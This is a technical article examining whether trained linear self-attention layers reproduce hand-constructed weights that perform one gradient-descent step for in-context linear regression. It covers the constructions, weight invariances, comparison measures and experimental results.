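# Do trained linear self-attention layers contain the weights of hand-built gradient descent?

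## Least squares in a prompt, linear attention and the claim under test

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to perform a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with a language model that receives the input text, or prompt, "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog". Anything the model extracts from the first two word pairs is extracted during the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output.

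Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do this well. One explanation is that their layers carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. This explanation is most exact for a single attention layer, without its usual nonlinearity, that solves linear regression problems. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) constructed weights by hand that make such a layer perform a gradient step. They then trained layers on regression problems and reported that in some cases the trained weights matched the hand-built ones. The comparison involves two small matrices, so the extent of the match can be checked entry by entry.

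### The task

Each prompt is a small regression problem with n input-output pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) and one further input, the query x_query, whose output is missing. Each input is a vector of d numbers, and each output is a single number given by the linear rule y_i = wᵀx_i. The coefficient vector w, called the task vector, is never included in the model's input. All pairs in a prompt share the same w, and each new prompt has a new one.

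*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) analyses a version in which w comes from the standard Gaussian distribution N(0, I) and the inputs come from N(0, Λ), where Λ is the inputs' covariance matrix. When Λ is the identity, the inputs vary equally in every direction and are called isotropic. Some versions include noise, such as the one in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023), which adds an independent Gaussian error to every y_i.

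The model returns a number ŷ for the query, and training adjusts the weights to lower the squared error averaged over prompts:

L = ½ E[(ŷ − wᵀx_query)²]

The average is over task vectors, example inputs and queries. This setup contains two nested learning problems. The outer problem is to find layer weights that work well over very many prompts. The inner problem is to use the n pairs in a single prompt to find w, or an approximation close enough to predict with, while the layer weights stay fixed. The outer problem is usually solved by gradient descent too, but the hand-built weights perform gradient descent on the inner problem.

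Each prompt has a new w, so the model has to solve the inner problem every time. Garg and colleagues checked whether it could instead rely on task vectors memorized in training. Their transformer was trained on 32 million task vectors, and using the best of these on a new prompt would give an expected error of about 0.2. The trained model's error was below 0.001 with 40 examples in 20 dimensions.

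Linear regression suits this kind of study because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the right answers are already known from statistics. Without noise, ordinary least squares (the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors on the pairs) recovers the exact w once the prompt has d independent examples. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian w, the best guess comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Gradient descent approximates either with less computation, so a researcher can ask which of these known procedures a trained model resembles.

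### One gradient step, with and without a preconditioner

For a candidate coefficient vector u, the least-squares loss on one prompt is

R(u) = (1/2n) Σ (uᵀx_i − y_i)²

and its gradient is (1/n) Σ (uᵀx_i − y_i) x_i. At the starting point u = 0 the first part of the bracket vanishes, which leaves −(1/n) Σ y_i x_i. A step of size η against the gradient therefore ends at

w_1 = (η/n) Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction for the query is

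w_1ᵀx_query = (η/n) Σ y_i (x_iᵀx_query).

This is a weighted sum of the outputs in the prompt, where each weight is the inner product of an example's input with the query. An attention layer's output has a very similar form, which is why the two are compared.

Substituting y_i = x_iᵀw gives w_1 = ηSw, where S = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ is the sample covariance of the inputs. In a long prompt S is close to Λ, so w_1 is close to ηΛw. For isotropic inputs, a step size of 1 then gives a w_1 close to w, so the prediction is accurate. For other inputs, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a single plain step does not bring w_1 close to w, and a longer prompt does not help. For example, if two coordinates have variances 4 and ¼ and w = (1, 1), the step ends near η·(4, ¼), and no choice of η brings both coordinates close to 1.

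A preconditioner does repair them. It is a d × d matrix A that multiplies the gradient before the step:

w_1 = A · (1/n) Σ y_i x_i

Plain gradient descent is the case A = ηI. In the example, setting A = Λ⁻¹, with ¼ and 4 on the diagonal, brings w_1 back to (1, 1). *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definition for multiple steps, with a separate matrix for each. A trained layer has to store A in its weights, so A is the same for every prompt. It can reflect what the prompts have in common, such as Λ, but not the sample covariance of a particular prompt, which exact least squares needs.

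### Linear self-attention

An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and updates each one with information from the others. For the regression task each token holds an input together with its output, and the query token has a zero where its output would go. Side by side, the tokens form a matrix with d + 1 rows and n + 1 columns:

```
E = | x_1  x_2  …  x_n  x_query |
    | y_1  y_2  …  y_n  0       |
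```

The layer has four weight matrices. The key matrix W_K and the query matrix W_Q determine how strongly token e_j influences token e_i, through the score (W_K e_j)ᵀ(W_Q e_i). The value matrix W_V determines what e_j contributes, and the projection matrix P maps that contribution back into the format of a token. Standard attention passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear self-attention (LSA) omits the softmax and uses the scores divided by n as weights, so the weights can be negative, as the inner products x_iᵀx_query in the gradient step often are.

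Written out, the four matrices only ever occur in two products. Zhang and colleagues merge them accordingly, into the key-query product W_KQ = W_KᵀW_Q and the projection-value product W_PV = P W_V. The layer is then

f(E) = E + W_PV E · (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / n

where the leading E is the residual connection, meaning that the layer adds to its tokens and does not replace them.

The merged form is the sensible one for comparing weights. Infinitely many pairs of key and query matrices have the same product (multiply W_K by any invertible matrix and W_Q by its inverse transpose), so a single entry of W_K means little by itself, while an entry of W_KQ has a definite effect. But merging can change how training proceeds. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites work in which layers with merged key and query matrices followed markedly different training paths from layers with separate ones.

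Real transformers use softmax, and dropping it is mostly a convenience. *Context Collapse* (2026) justifies dropping it because the loss can then be computed explicitly, and cites a linear regression experiment in which one linear attention head did at least as well as two softmax heads.

### Which entries affect the prediction

The prediction ŷ is the bottom-right entry of f(E), the slot where the query's output was missing. The residual connection contributes nothing to it, because the slot starts at zero. Only the last row of W_PV feeds the bottom row of the output. On the other side, W_KQ multiplies the query token, whose last coordinate is zero, so the last column of W_KQ drops out. With names for the blocks that remain, and dots for the entries that have no effect, the two matrices look like this:

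```
W_PV = | ·    · |        W_KQ = | B    · |
       | vᵀ   c |               | bᵀ   · |
```

Here B is a d × d matrix, v and b are vectors of length d, and c is a number. In this notation the formula of Zhang and colleagues reads

ŷ = [vᵀ  c] · (EEᵀ/n) · [B ; bᵀ] · x_query

where the semicolon means that B sits on top of bᵀ. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, find the same irrelevant column in a model that trains only the key-query product and fixes the value matrix at the identity.

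The two matrices have 2(d + 1)² entries in total, and half of them affect ŷ. With ten-dimensional inputs, that is 121 out of 242. The loss does not depend on the other half, so gradient training of the merged matrices leaves those entries at their initial values unless weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks them. A trained layer can therefore have quite different weights from a hand-built one and still give the same prediction on every prompt. This holds for one layer with the prediction taken at its output. In a stack, later layers use the whole token, so entries that had no effect in the single layer can start to matter.

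Multiplying out the formula shows what a layer can do with the entries that count. The matrix EEᵀ/n contains S in its top-left block (plus a small term from the query), Sw beside it, and the number wᵀSw in the corner. The prediction is the sum of four terms:

- c · wᵀS B x_query
- vᵀ(S + x_query x_queryᵀ/n) B x_query
- (vᵀSw)(bᵀx_query)
- c · (wᵀSw)(bᵀx_query)

Since Sw equals (1/n) Σ y_i x_i, the term c · wᵀS B x_query is the prediction after one preconditioned gradient step from zero, with A = cBᵀ. The other three terms have no counterpart in gradient descent. The term with v and B does not depend on the outputs in the prompt, and the term with c and b grows with the squares of those outputs. The hand-built weights remove all three terms by setting v = 0 and b = 0.

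Zhang and colleagues let the query token attend to itself, whereas Ahn and colleagues mask it out and Mahankali and colleagues leave it out of the sum. Including it adds the term x_query x_queryᵀ/n, which is multiplied by v, so the difference disappears whenever v is zero.

Each term in the expansion is a low-degree polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, while ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from those numbers. Mahankali and colleagues use this to explain why a single LSA layer cannot reproduce the ridge solution exactly, whatever its weights. One gradient step is a candidate for the best approximation the layer can produce.

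### Three claims about attention and gradient descent

The statement that attention "does gradient descent" has at least three readings, and they need different evidence.

The weakest is the existence claim that some setting of the weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent. One proves it by writing down the weights and multiplying out. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, did this for transformers with softmax and feed-forward layers. They showed that a fixed number of layers, with a hidden size proportional to d, is enough for a gradient step on one example. They noted that such proofs concern what a transformer can "implement (though not necessarily learn)". Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, emphasize the same distinction more strongly. They argue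 that hand-built weights, or models trained specifically on regression prompts, offer little support for the much broader idea that language models trained on ordinary text learn in context by gradient descent.

A behavioural claim is that trained models predict what gradient descent would predict. Early experiments compared predictions, and those with large softmax transformers did not point to a single gradient step. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on 20-dimensional problems. Its error, scaled by the dimension, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, comparable to least squares. The model did far better than a baseline that estimated w by averaging the products y_i x_i, which is one gradient step with η = 1.

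Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement more directly. They compared a trained model's predictions with those of textbook algorithms on the same prompts, and compared the linear coefficients implied by each set of predictions. On noiseless eight-dimensional problems, their 16-layer model stayed close to least squares and was clearly further from one step of gradient descent, though models of other depths resembled other algorithms. Both measures use only outputs, so they can't distinguish two procedures that agree on the test prompts. *Gradient descent in activation space*, a LessWrong post on the work of von Oswald and colleagues, describes the same weakness in matching losses and predictions.

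The claim under test is that training produces the same weight matrices as the hand-built construction, apart from entries that don't affect the output and rescalings that cancel out. If the claim is true, the trained and hand-built layers make the same predictions on every prompt, including prompts unlike any in training. Researchers can check the claim directly only because an LSA layer is so small.

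Part of the interest came from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser, and the training procedure that produced it is the base optimiser. On their account, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and not on its input-output behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle. A model's weights are therefore more direct evidence of mesa-optimisation than its predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues described their trained transformers as mesa-optimisers, and a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in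 Transformers* (2023), extended the hypothesis to models trained to predict the next token. Commenters in an Alignment Forum discussion disagreed over whether taking a gradient step on one fixed loss makes a model a mesa-optimiser.

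## Hand-built weights that perform one gradient step

The hand-built weights come from Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues. It generalizes the previous section's step from zero by letting the linear model start from any fixed weights W_0 and letting each output have several coordinates. W_0 is a matrix with one row per output coordinate, so it is a row vector of length d when the output has a single coordinate.

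### A gradient step as a change to the targets

During the forward pass an attention layer changes only its tokens, so the gradient step needs a form in which the data move and the model stays where it is. Starting from W_0, one step on the loss (1/2n) Σ ‖Wx_i − y_i‖² changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/n) Σ (W_0x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

After the step, the model's error on example i is (W_0 + ΔW)x_i − y_i. The same quantity, with the terms grouped differently, is

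W_0x_i − (y_i − ΔWx_i)

This is the error of the old weights on a new target, y_i − ΔWx_i. The loss is therefore the same whether one adds ΔW to the weights or subtracts ΔWx_i from each target y_i. An attention layer can do the subtraction because the targets are part of its input tokens.

### The weights, multiplied out

The construction is

```
W_K = W_Q = | I  0 |      W_V = | 0     0 |      P = (η/n) · identity
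            | 0  0 |            | W_0  −I |
```

The I in the key and query matrices is d × d. The I in W_V has one row per output coordinate, so with a single output it is the number 1. P includes the factor 1/n because the layer of von Oswald and colleagues does not divide by n. In the previous section's layer, which does, P would be η times the identity.

The layer updates a token e_j = (x_j, y_j) using the context tokens e_i = (x_i, y_i).

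1. The key of e_i is W_K e_i = (x_i, 0), and the query vector of e_j is W_Q e_j = (x_j, 0). Both matrices delete the output.
2. The score between them is the inner product x_iᵀx_j.
3. The value of e_i is W_V e_i = (0, W_0x_i − y_i), the starting model's error on example i.
4. The sum of the values, each multiplied by its score, is (0, Σ (W_0x_i − y_i) x_iᵀx_j).
5. P multiplies this by η/n, which gives (0, −ΔWx_j) by the definition of ΔW.
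6. The residual connection adds the result to the token, which becomes (x_j, y_j − ΔWx_j).

The inputs are unchanged and every target has moved by the required amount. No token contains the updated weights W_0 + ΔW.

The query token has no target to shift, so Von Oswald and colleagues put −W_0x_query, the starting model's prediction with the sign reversed, in its last slot. The six steps then subtract ΔWx_query, which gives −(W_0 + ΔW)x_query. Multiplying by −1 gives the updated model's prediction, and the final linear map that transformers usually have can do this.

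The construction works only if the sum leaves out the query token. If the query token also supplied a key and a value, its value would be 2W_0x_query, and the prediction would gain the term −(2η/n) ‖x_query‖² W_0x_query. That term is cubic in the query, and no gradient step on the context examples produces it. The term disappears when W_0 is zero.

In the block notation of the previous section, the construction has B = I, b = 0, c = −η and v = ηW_0ᵀ. The entry v is nonzero only when gradient descent starts from a nonzero W_0. It makes the layer subtract ηW_0Sx_query from the prediction, which is the part of the gradient step that comes from the starting model's own outputs. Like a preconditioner, W_0 and η are part of the layer's weights and are the same for every prompt.

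### The step from zero

Setting W_0 = 0 removes most of this. The bottom row of W_V becomes (0, −1), and the query token becomes (x_query, 0), as in the task. After the sign flip, the prediction is the weighted sum from the previous section, (η/n) Σ y_i (x_iᵀx_query).

Zero is a natural starting guess for W_0 when the task vectors are symmetric around zero. Von Oswald and colleagues also report that the assumption W_0 ≈ 0 held in their experiments when training began from small attention weights. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that recurrent networks, which read the pairs one at a time, also learn to compute the sum, so it does not require attention.

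Mahankali and colleagues write the same layer using the key and query matrices above and a value matrix W_V with η in the bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere. A readout vector (0, 1) picks out the last coordinate of the query token. They sum the squared errors instead of averaging them, so their η corresponds to η/n here.

Their version has no minus sign and needs no sign flip at the end. Either sign works in a single layer, because the context tokens aren't used afterwards. The minus sign matters when layers are stacked, because a positive entry moves the context targets in the wrong direction, to y_j + ΔWx_j, and a second layer would then take its step on the wrong problem.

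### Adding a preconditioner

To get a preconditioned step, one replaces the identity in the key-query product by a d × d matrix A, for example by leaving W_K alone and putting A in the top-left block of W_Q. The score becomes x_iᵀAx_query. With the factor 1/n and the sign arranged as before, the prediction is

ŷ = (1/n) Σ y_i x_iᵀAx_query = (Aᵀ · (1/n) Σ y_i x_i)ᵀ x_query

The expression in brackets is a gradient step from zero with preconditioner Aᵀ. Lemma 1 of Ahn and colleagues gives this result with A in place of Aᵀ, but the transpose is needed unless A is symmetric.

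The preconditioner A has to go into the key-query product. With a single output, only one entry of the projection-value product multiplies y_i, and that number can rescale the step but can't treat two input directions differently. A d × d block is available only where the layer compares inputs. The algebra works for every A, so it doesn't determine the best choice, which depends on the inputs' covariance and the prompt length.

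The three versions place signs and constants differently. In the table, diag(M, c) is the matrix with M in its top-left block, c in its bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere.

| Version | W_KQ | W_PV | Factor 1/n | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues, W_0 = 0 | diag(I, 0) | diag(0, −η/n) | in P | minus the last entry |
| Mahankali and colleagues | diag(I, 0) | diag(0, η) | absorbed into η | the last entry |
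| Ahn and colleagues | diag(−A, 0) | diag(0, 1) | in the layer | minus the last entry |

With A = ηI and matching constants, all three give the same prediction on every prompt. More generally, von Oswald and colleagues point out that multiplying W_PV by a number s and dividing W_KQ by s leaves the output unchanged. The output therefore determines only the product of the two matrices' scales, not the scale of either matrix.

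### An example with three pairs

Let w = (2, −1) and x_query = (3, 1), so that the correct answer is 5. The prompt contains three pairs:

| x_i | y_i | Score x_iᵀx_query | y_i × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | −2 | 2 | −4 |

For the gradient step from zero with η = 1, the vectors y_i x_i sum to (2, 0) + (1, 1) + (0, −4) = (3, −3). Dividing by 3 gives w_1 = (1, −1), and the prediction is 3 − 1 = 2.

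The attention layer adds up the last column, 6 + 4 − 4 = 6, and divides by 3, which also gives 2. Gradient descent builds a coefficient vector and then applies it to the query, whereas the layer first compares each example with the query and then adds the resulting numbers.

Starting from W_0 = (1, 1) uses the rest of Proposition 1. The starting model predicts 1, 2 and 2, with errors of −1, 1 and 4. The gradient is (1/3)[(−1, 0) + (1, 1) + (0, 8)] = (0, 3), so the step changes the weights to (1, −2), which predict 1 for the query. In the layer, the query's last slot starts at −W_0x_query = −4. The errors multiplied by the scores sum to −3 + 4 + 8 = 9. Adding a third of that sum brings the slot to −1, and flipping the sign gives the same prediction, 1.

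The context targets change from 2, 1, −2 to 2, 4, 4. The old weights (1, 1) have errors −1, −2, −2 on these new targets. The new weights (1, −2) have the same errors on the original targets, as the regrouping at the start of this section implies.

Neither prediction is close to 5, but a preconditioner helps. With A = diag(2, ½), the step from zero ends at (2, −½) and predicts 5.5. The layer's scores become 6, 6.5 and 1, so it also predicts (12 + 6.5 − 2)/3 = 5.5. The sample covariance S for this prompt has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 5/3), and with A = S⁻¹ the step ends at (2, −1) and predicts the correct answer, 5.

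*Test-time regression* (2025) treats these two cases as the ends of a scale. At one end, linear attention is one gradient step without preconditioning, and at the other, an ideal linear memory is one step with perfect preconditioning. A trained layer, whose A is fixed, lies somewhere between them.

### Fast weights

The arithmetic of the construction predates transformers. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described fast weight programmers, in which a slow network, trained by gradient descent, changes the weights of a fast network as inputs arrive. In one version, the slow network produces two vectors for each input and adds their outer product to the fast network's weight matrix.

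Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that attention without softmax has the same form. With keys k_i, values v_i and a query vector q, the layer computes

Σ v_i (k_iᵀq) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q

The matrix in brackets is a fast weight matrix, and each token adds one outer product to it. In the hand-built layer with W_0 = 0 and the positive sign, k_i is x_i and v_i is (η/n)y_i, so this matrix is ΔW. The regrouping shows that this matrix is the learned linear model, and that the layer multiplies the query by it even though no token contains it.

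Schlag and colleagues studied the matrix as a memory. A key retrieves its own value without interference only if it is orthogonal to the other keys, and at most d keys of dimension d can be mutually orthogonal. With more than d keys, the stored values interfere with each other. In regression, the same overlap between inputs makes it possible to predict the output for a new input, but it also distorts the prediction whenever S differs from the identity. In the example above, the input (1, 1) overlaps with both other inputs.

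Their remedy was to store only the error. Before writing, their modified layer retrieves the value that the memory currently holds for the key, and then updates

W ← W + β(v_i − Wk_i) k_iᵀ

with a write strength β that the model computes for each token. This is the delta rule of Widrow and Hoff (1960). It is also a gradient step of size β on the squared error ½‖Wk_i − v_i‖² for a single pair, so a variant of linear attention was already doing gradient descent in its forward pass in 2021.

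Von Oswald and colleagues credit this work and differ from it in two respects. First, they put inputs and targets together in the tokens, so the loss is the regression loss of the prompt. Second, they need no modified layer. The delta rule computes each error using the current W, which changes with every token, whereas Proposition 1 computes all errors using the same W_0. Since W_V can hold W_0, an ordinary linear layer can compute all the errors at once and sum them.

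Linear attention can also be derived from gradient descent. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (Ren and Liu, 2023) traces this derivation to Aizerman and colleagues (1964) and Irie and colleagues (2022). Gradient descent on a linear layer adds an outer product e_i x_iᵀ for each training example, where e_i is the error signal times the step size. The trained layer's output on a test input is therefore W_0x_test, its output before training, plus linear attention with the e_i as values and the x_i as keys. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) derives the same form for models that update a small internal network while they read a sequence.

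This identity holds for any differentiable loss, so it is weak evidence about a trained transformer. Ren and Liu object that interpretations built on it do not specify which loss and which training data the supposed gradient descent uses. Proposition 1 specifies both. It can use the squared loss because the error signal of that loss, W_0x_i − y_i, is a linear function of the token, which a value matrix can compute. For the absolute error, the signal would be the sign of that difference, which a value matrix cannot compute because it is not linear.

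The slot assignment (keys and queries read inputs, values read outputs) also partly carries over to softmax attention. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives that, as the context grows, the output of a softmax head with these weights points in the same direction as one gradient step from zero on the population loss. Its length includes a factor that depends on the query, so it matches a single fixed step size less closely than in the linear case.

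### A longer construction for standard transformers

Akyürek and colleagues built their gradient step for transformers whose layers combine softmax attention with an MLP (a small feed-forward network applied to each token). Their proof breaks the step into elementary operations that copy entries from one token to another, apply an affine map, or multiply. One step on one example takes a chain of nine such operations, and each operation takes a full transformer layer.

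Most of the effort goes into getting around the nonlinearities. Position codes with very large entries push the softmax to select a single earlier token. For multiplication they use the MLP's activation function GeLU, which is approximately quadratic near zero apart from a linear term. For small a and b,

ab ≈ √(π/2) · (GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b))

Linear attention computes the products directly, since each contribution to the output multiplies a key, a query vector and a value. This is the main reason one layer is enough for Proposition 1. That layer also handles all n examples in one sum, while the chain processes them one after another and needs a number of layers proportional to n for a single pass. The chain is more general, since it includes a ridge penalty and writes the updated coefficient vector explicitly into the hidden state, where later layers can use it.

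A chain of this kind is a poor template for trained weights, because it depends on particular position codes, scratch space and very large constants, and many other arrangements would compute the same step. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions but not weights. They also trained probes, which are small auxiliary models trained to recover a quantity from a network's hidden states. On four-dimensional problems, the probes recovered Σ y_i x_i from around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from around layer 12, so the network held the expected quantities in a sensible order. But a nonlinear probe did better than a linear one, which suggests that the trained network encodes these quantities nonlinearly, unlike the construction. Von Oswald and colleagues accordingly wrote that it was "not clear that optimization finds" weights that coincide with the chain.

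## How trained weights are compared with the construction, and what was found

Since layers with very different weights can make identical predictions, an entry-by-entry comparison has to start by removing the differences that have no effect.

### Differences that leave the output unchanged

Merging the key and query matrices removes many of these differences, because a suitable change to W_Q cancels any invertible change to W_K. For example, rotating all key and query vectors together preserves their inner products. Similarly, replacing W_V and P with DW_V and PD⁻¹, for any invertible D, leaves the product PW_V unchanged.

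Ordinary transformers have these freedoms too. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes them for softmax attention, where a layer's attention heads can also be reordered. It notes that some position encodings restrict these freedoms. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), almost all multi-head attention layers have no others.

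After merging, W_PV can still be multiplied by a nonzero factor s and W_KQ divided by s without changing the layer's outputs, as in the previous section. Softmax attention doesn't allow this, because larger scores make the attention weights more unequal. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) prove in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that the outputs of almost every linear attention layer determine its merged matrices up to this factor.

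Their theorem assumes that one can observe the whole output for arbitrary tokens. In the regression task, the prediction is a single entry of the output, and half of the merged entries never affect it. The tokens are not arbitrary either, since every pair satisfies y_i = wᵀx_i. This restriction could in principle hide further differences between layers. To see whether it does, group the four terms of the prediction from the first section by how they depend on w:

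- without w: vᵀ(S + x_query x_queryᵀ/n) B x_query
- linear in w: wᵀS(cB + vbᵀ) x_query
- quadratic in w: c · (wᵀSw)(bᵀx_query)

The gradient step from zero predicts ηwᵀSx_query, which is linear in w. If a layer matches this prediction on every prompt, its quadratic term in w must vanish, so either c or b is zero. If c were zero, the linear term would require vbᵀ = ηI, which is impossible for d ≥ 2 because vbᵀ has rank at most one. So b is zero and B = (η/c)I. The term without w must also vanish, which then requires v to be zero. With two or more input dimensions, a layer that matches the gradient step on every prompt must therefore have the construction's weights, up to the factor s, in every entry that affects the prediction.

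There is an exception when the input has one dimension, because the keys could then be computed from the outputs and the values from the inputs without changing the product y_i x_i x_query. By the theorem of Henry and colleagues, this exchange is possible only when both merged matrices have rank one.

### Rotating the data

Rotating the key and query vectors together does not change the layer's behaviour, but rotating the data changes the prompts. If every input x becomes Ux, where U is a rotation, a layer that used the preconditioner A needs UAUᵀ to make the same predictions. The optimal one-layer weights derived by Ahn and colleagues follow this rule. When the inputs' covariance is UΛUᵀ, with Λ diagonal, the best preconditioner is UDUᵀ, where D is also diagonal.

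For example, the preconditioner diag(¼, 4) from the first section suits inputs with variances 4 and ¼. If the data are rotated by 45 degrees, the equivalent preconditioner has 2.125 in both diagonal entries and −1.875 in both off-diagonal entries. The layer still performs the same procedure, only in rotated coordinates, but a reader who saw only the second matrix might conclude that it mixes coordinates in some complicated way.

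The key-query block for plain gradient descent is a multiple of the identity in any orthogonal coordinate system, since U(ηI)Uᵀ = ηI, so a heat map is a fair test for it. To test for a preconditioned step, one has to know the covariance of the inputs before deciding which pattern to look for.

### Matching the scale and averaging

Von Oswald and colleagues remove the remaining freedom, the factor s, with a simple correction. They compute β, the mean of the diagonal of the trained W_KQ, and then set

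W_KQ ← W_KQ / β and W_PV ← βW_PV

The correction does not change the layer's output. If the trained key-query block is a multiple of the identity, the correction turns it into the identity, as in the construction, and moves the scalar factor into W_PV, where it becomes part of the step size.

The mean of the diagonal is also the multiple of the identity that fits a matrix best. Ahn and colleagues use it in their measure of how far a matrix M is from plain gradient descent,

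Dist(M, I) = min over α of ‖M − αI‖_F / ‖M‖_F

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The minimum occurs when α is the mean of M's diagonal. The distance is 0 for any nonzero multiple of the identity. It is about 0.66 for diag(¼, 4), and it stays the same when the data rotate.

After the rescaling, von Oswald and colleagues average each trained matrix with its constructed counterpart and measure the loss of the resulting layer. This interpolation test draws on work that compared separately trained networks, where researchers first permuted one network's hidden units to match the other's. A single attention layer needs only the rescaling.

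Without dividing by β, the test could fail for two layers that make identical predictions. Suppose the trained W_KQ is s times the constructed one, and the trained W_PV is the constructed one divided by s. Averaging the trained and constructed weights then gives a layer whose step is (2 + s + 1/s)/4 times the correct size. This factor is 1.125 for s = 2 but about 3 for s = 10. For s = −1, where both trained matrices have the opposite sign, the averaged layer always predicts zero. Dividing by β removes these differences in both sign and size.

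Passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the two layers agree on W_PV after the correction and differ only in W_KQ, the prediction is linear in W_KQ and the squared error is convex in it. The loss at the midpoint then can't exceed the average of the losses at the two ends. If those losses are equal, averaging the weights can't increase the loss, so the layers pass. The test can fail only when both matrices differ. Even then, a pass adds little information when the weights are already nearly equal, because small changes in the weights cause small changes in the loss. Comparing the corrected matrices directly is more informative.

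### The one-layer experiment

In the main experiment of von Oswald and colleagues, each prompt contained ten input-output pairs, with ten-dimensional inputs and one-dimensional outputs. They drew each input coordinate uniformly from (−1, 1) and each task vector from a standard Gaussian, and added no noise. They trained the layer from small initial weights with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, drawing 2,048 new tasks for each batch.

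The control was a second LSA layer with the hand-built weights and W_0 = 0. Its only adjustable number was the step size η, which the researchers chose by a line search over 10,000 tasks. The trained layer learned its own step size without access to this value.

A calculation in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* gives the best η for uniform inputs exactly. Let σ² be the variance of an input coordinate, and let η multiply the sum of the errors, without the factor 1/n. The expected squared error after the step, as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, is

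1 − 2ησ²n + η²σ⁴n(n + d − 1/5)

The minimum is at η = 1/(σ²(n + d − 1/5)). For n = d = 10 and σ² = 1/3, this is about 0.15, or 1.5 for the averaged loss. The best single step leaves 49% of the squared error, while least squares would leave none here, so a layer that matches that step is still a poor regression algorithm.

The trained layer's loss fell to that of gradient descent, after a plateau in some runs. On the published plot, the loss falls from about 0.4 to about 0.2, which is consistent with the predicted ratio. The absolute values don't fit the stated set-up, in which always predicting zero has an expected squared error of 10/3. Drawing inputs from between −½ and ½ and halving the squared error would give 0.42 and 0.21. The ratio is the same under both set-ups, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

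Equal losses do not imply equal predictions, so the researchers also compared the two layers on 10,000 validation tasks with three measures:

- the distance between their predictions
- the cosine similarity between their sensitivities, meaning the derivatives of the predictions with respect to x_query
- the distance between those sensitivities

The constructed layer's prediction is linear in the query, so the prediction's sensitivity to the query is the coefficient vector w_1 that the gradient step produces. The measure therefore compares the linear models that the two layers implicitly fit to a prompt. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of these vectors, while the distances also reflect a difference in step size.

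In runs with five random seeds, the cosine similarity approached 1 and both distances became small during training. Von Oswald and colleagues report excellent agreement over a wide range of hyperparameters. They did not expect exact agreement, because a trained layer's weights could contain a nonzero starting model W_0.

In this setting, the coefficient vector from one gradient step typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 with the true w. A model that had learned least squares would therefore have had a cosine similarity clearly below the observed value of nearly 1, and a much lower loss.

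Pictures of the weights show the match most directly. After the scale correction, the first ten diagonal entries of the trained W_KQ are nearly equal, and all its other entries are near zero. The trained W_PV has a single large entry, in the bottom-right corner. The construction has the same pattern, and the researchers write that one can check the agreement by eye.

Half of the 242 entries in these pictures do not affect the prediction and stay near zero mainly because training started from small weights, so only the other 121 are evidence of what the layer learned. One of them corresponds to the free scale, which leaves 120 independent ways the trained layer could have differed from the construction. Most of these are the 90 off-diagonal entries of B and the 20 entries of v and b.

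The experiment does not distinguish plain gradient descent from preconditioned gradient descent with a well-chosen preconditioner A. The input coordinates are independent and have equal variance, so there is no reason to use different step sizes in different directions. Even if a layer could learn any preconditioner, training should still favor a multiple of the identity.

### Larger inputs and repeated steps

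Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether the trained layer also matches gradient descent on prompts unlike those in training. In one test, they drew the inputs from (−α, α) instead of (−1, 1), with α between 0.5 and 2. In another, they multiplied the task vectors by α. The trained layer, the constructed layer and their average had the same loss in both tests.

That loss rose steeply for large inputs. Replacing σ² by α²σ² in the formula above, with η fixed at its best value for α = 1, shows by how much:

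| Input range α | Squared error relative to always predicting zero |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 5.04 |

At twice the training range, one gradient step is about five times worse than ignoring the examples. The step size is fixed in the weights, so neither the trained layer nor the constructed one can reduce it when the inputs are large. If the trained layer had learned a method that adjusts to the scale of a prompt, its curve would have differed from gradient descent's.

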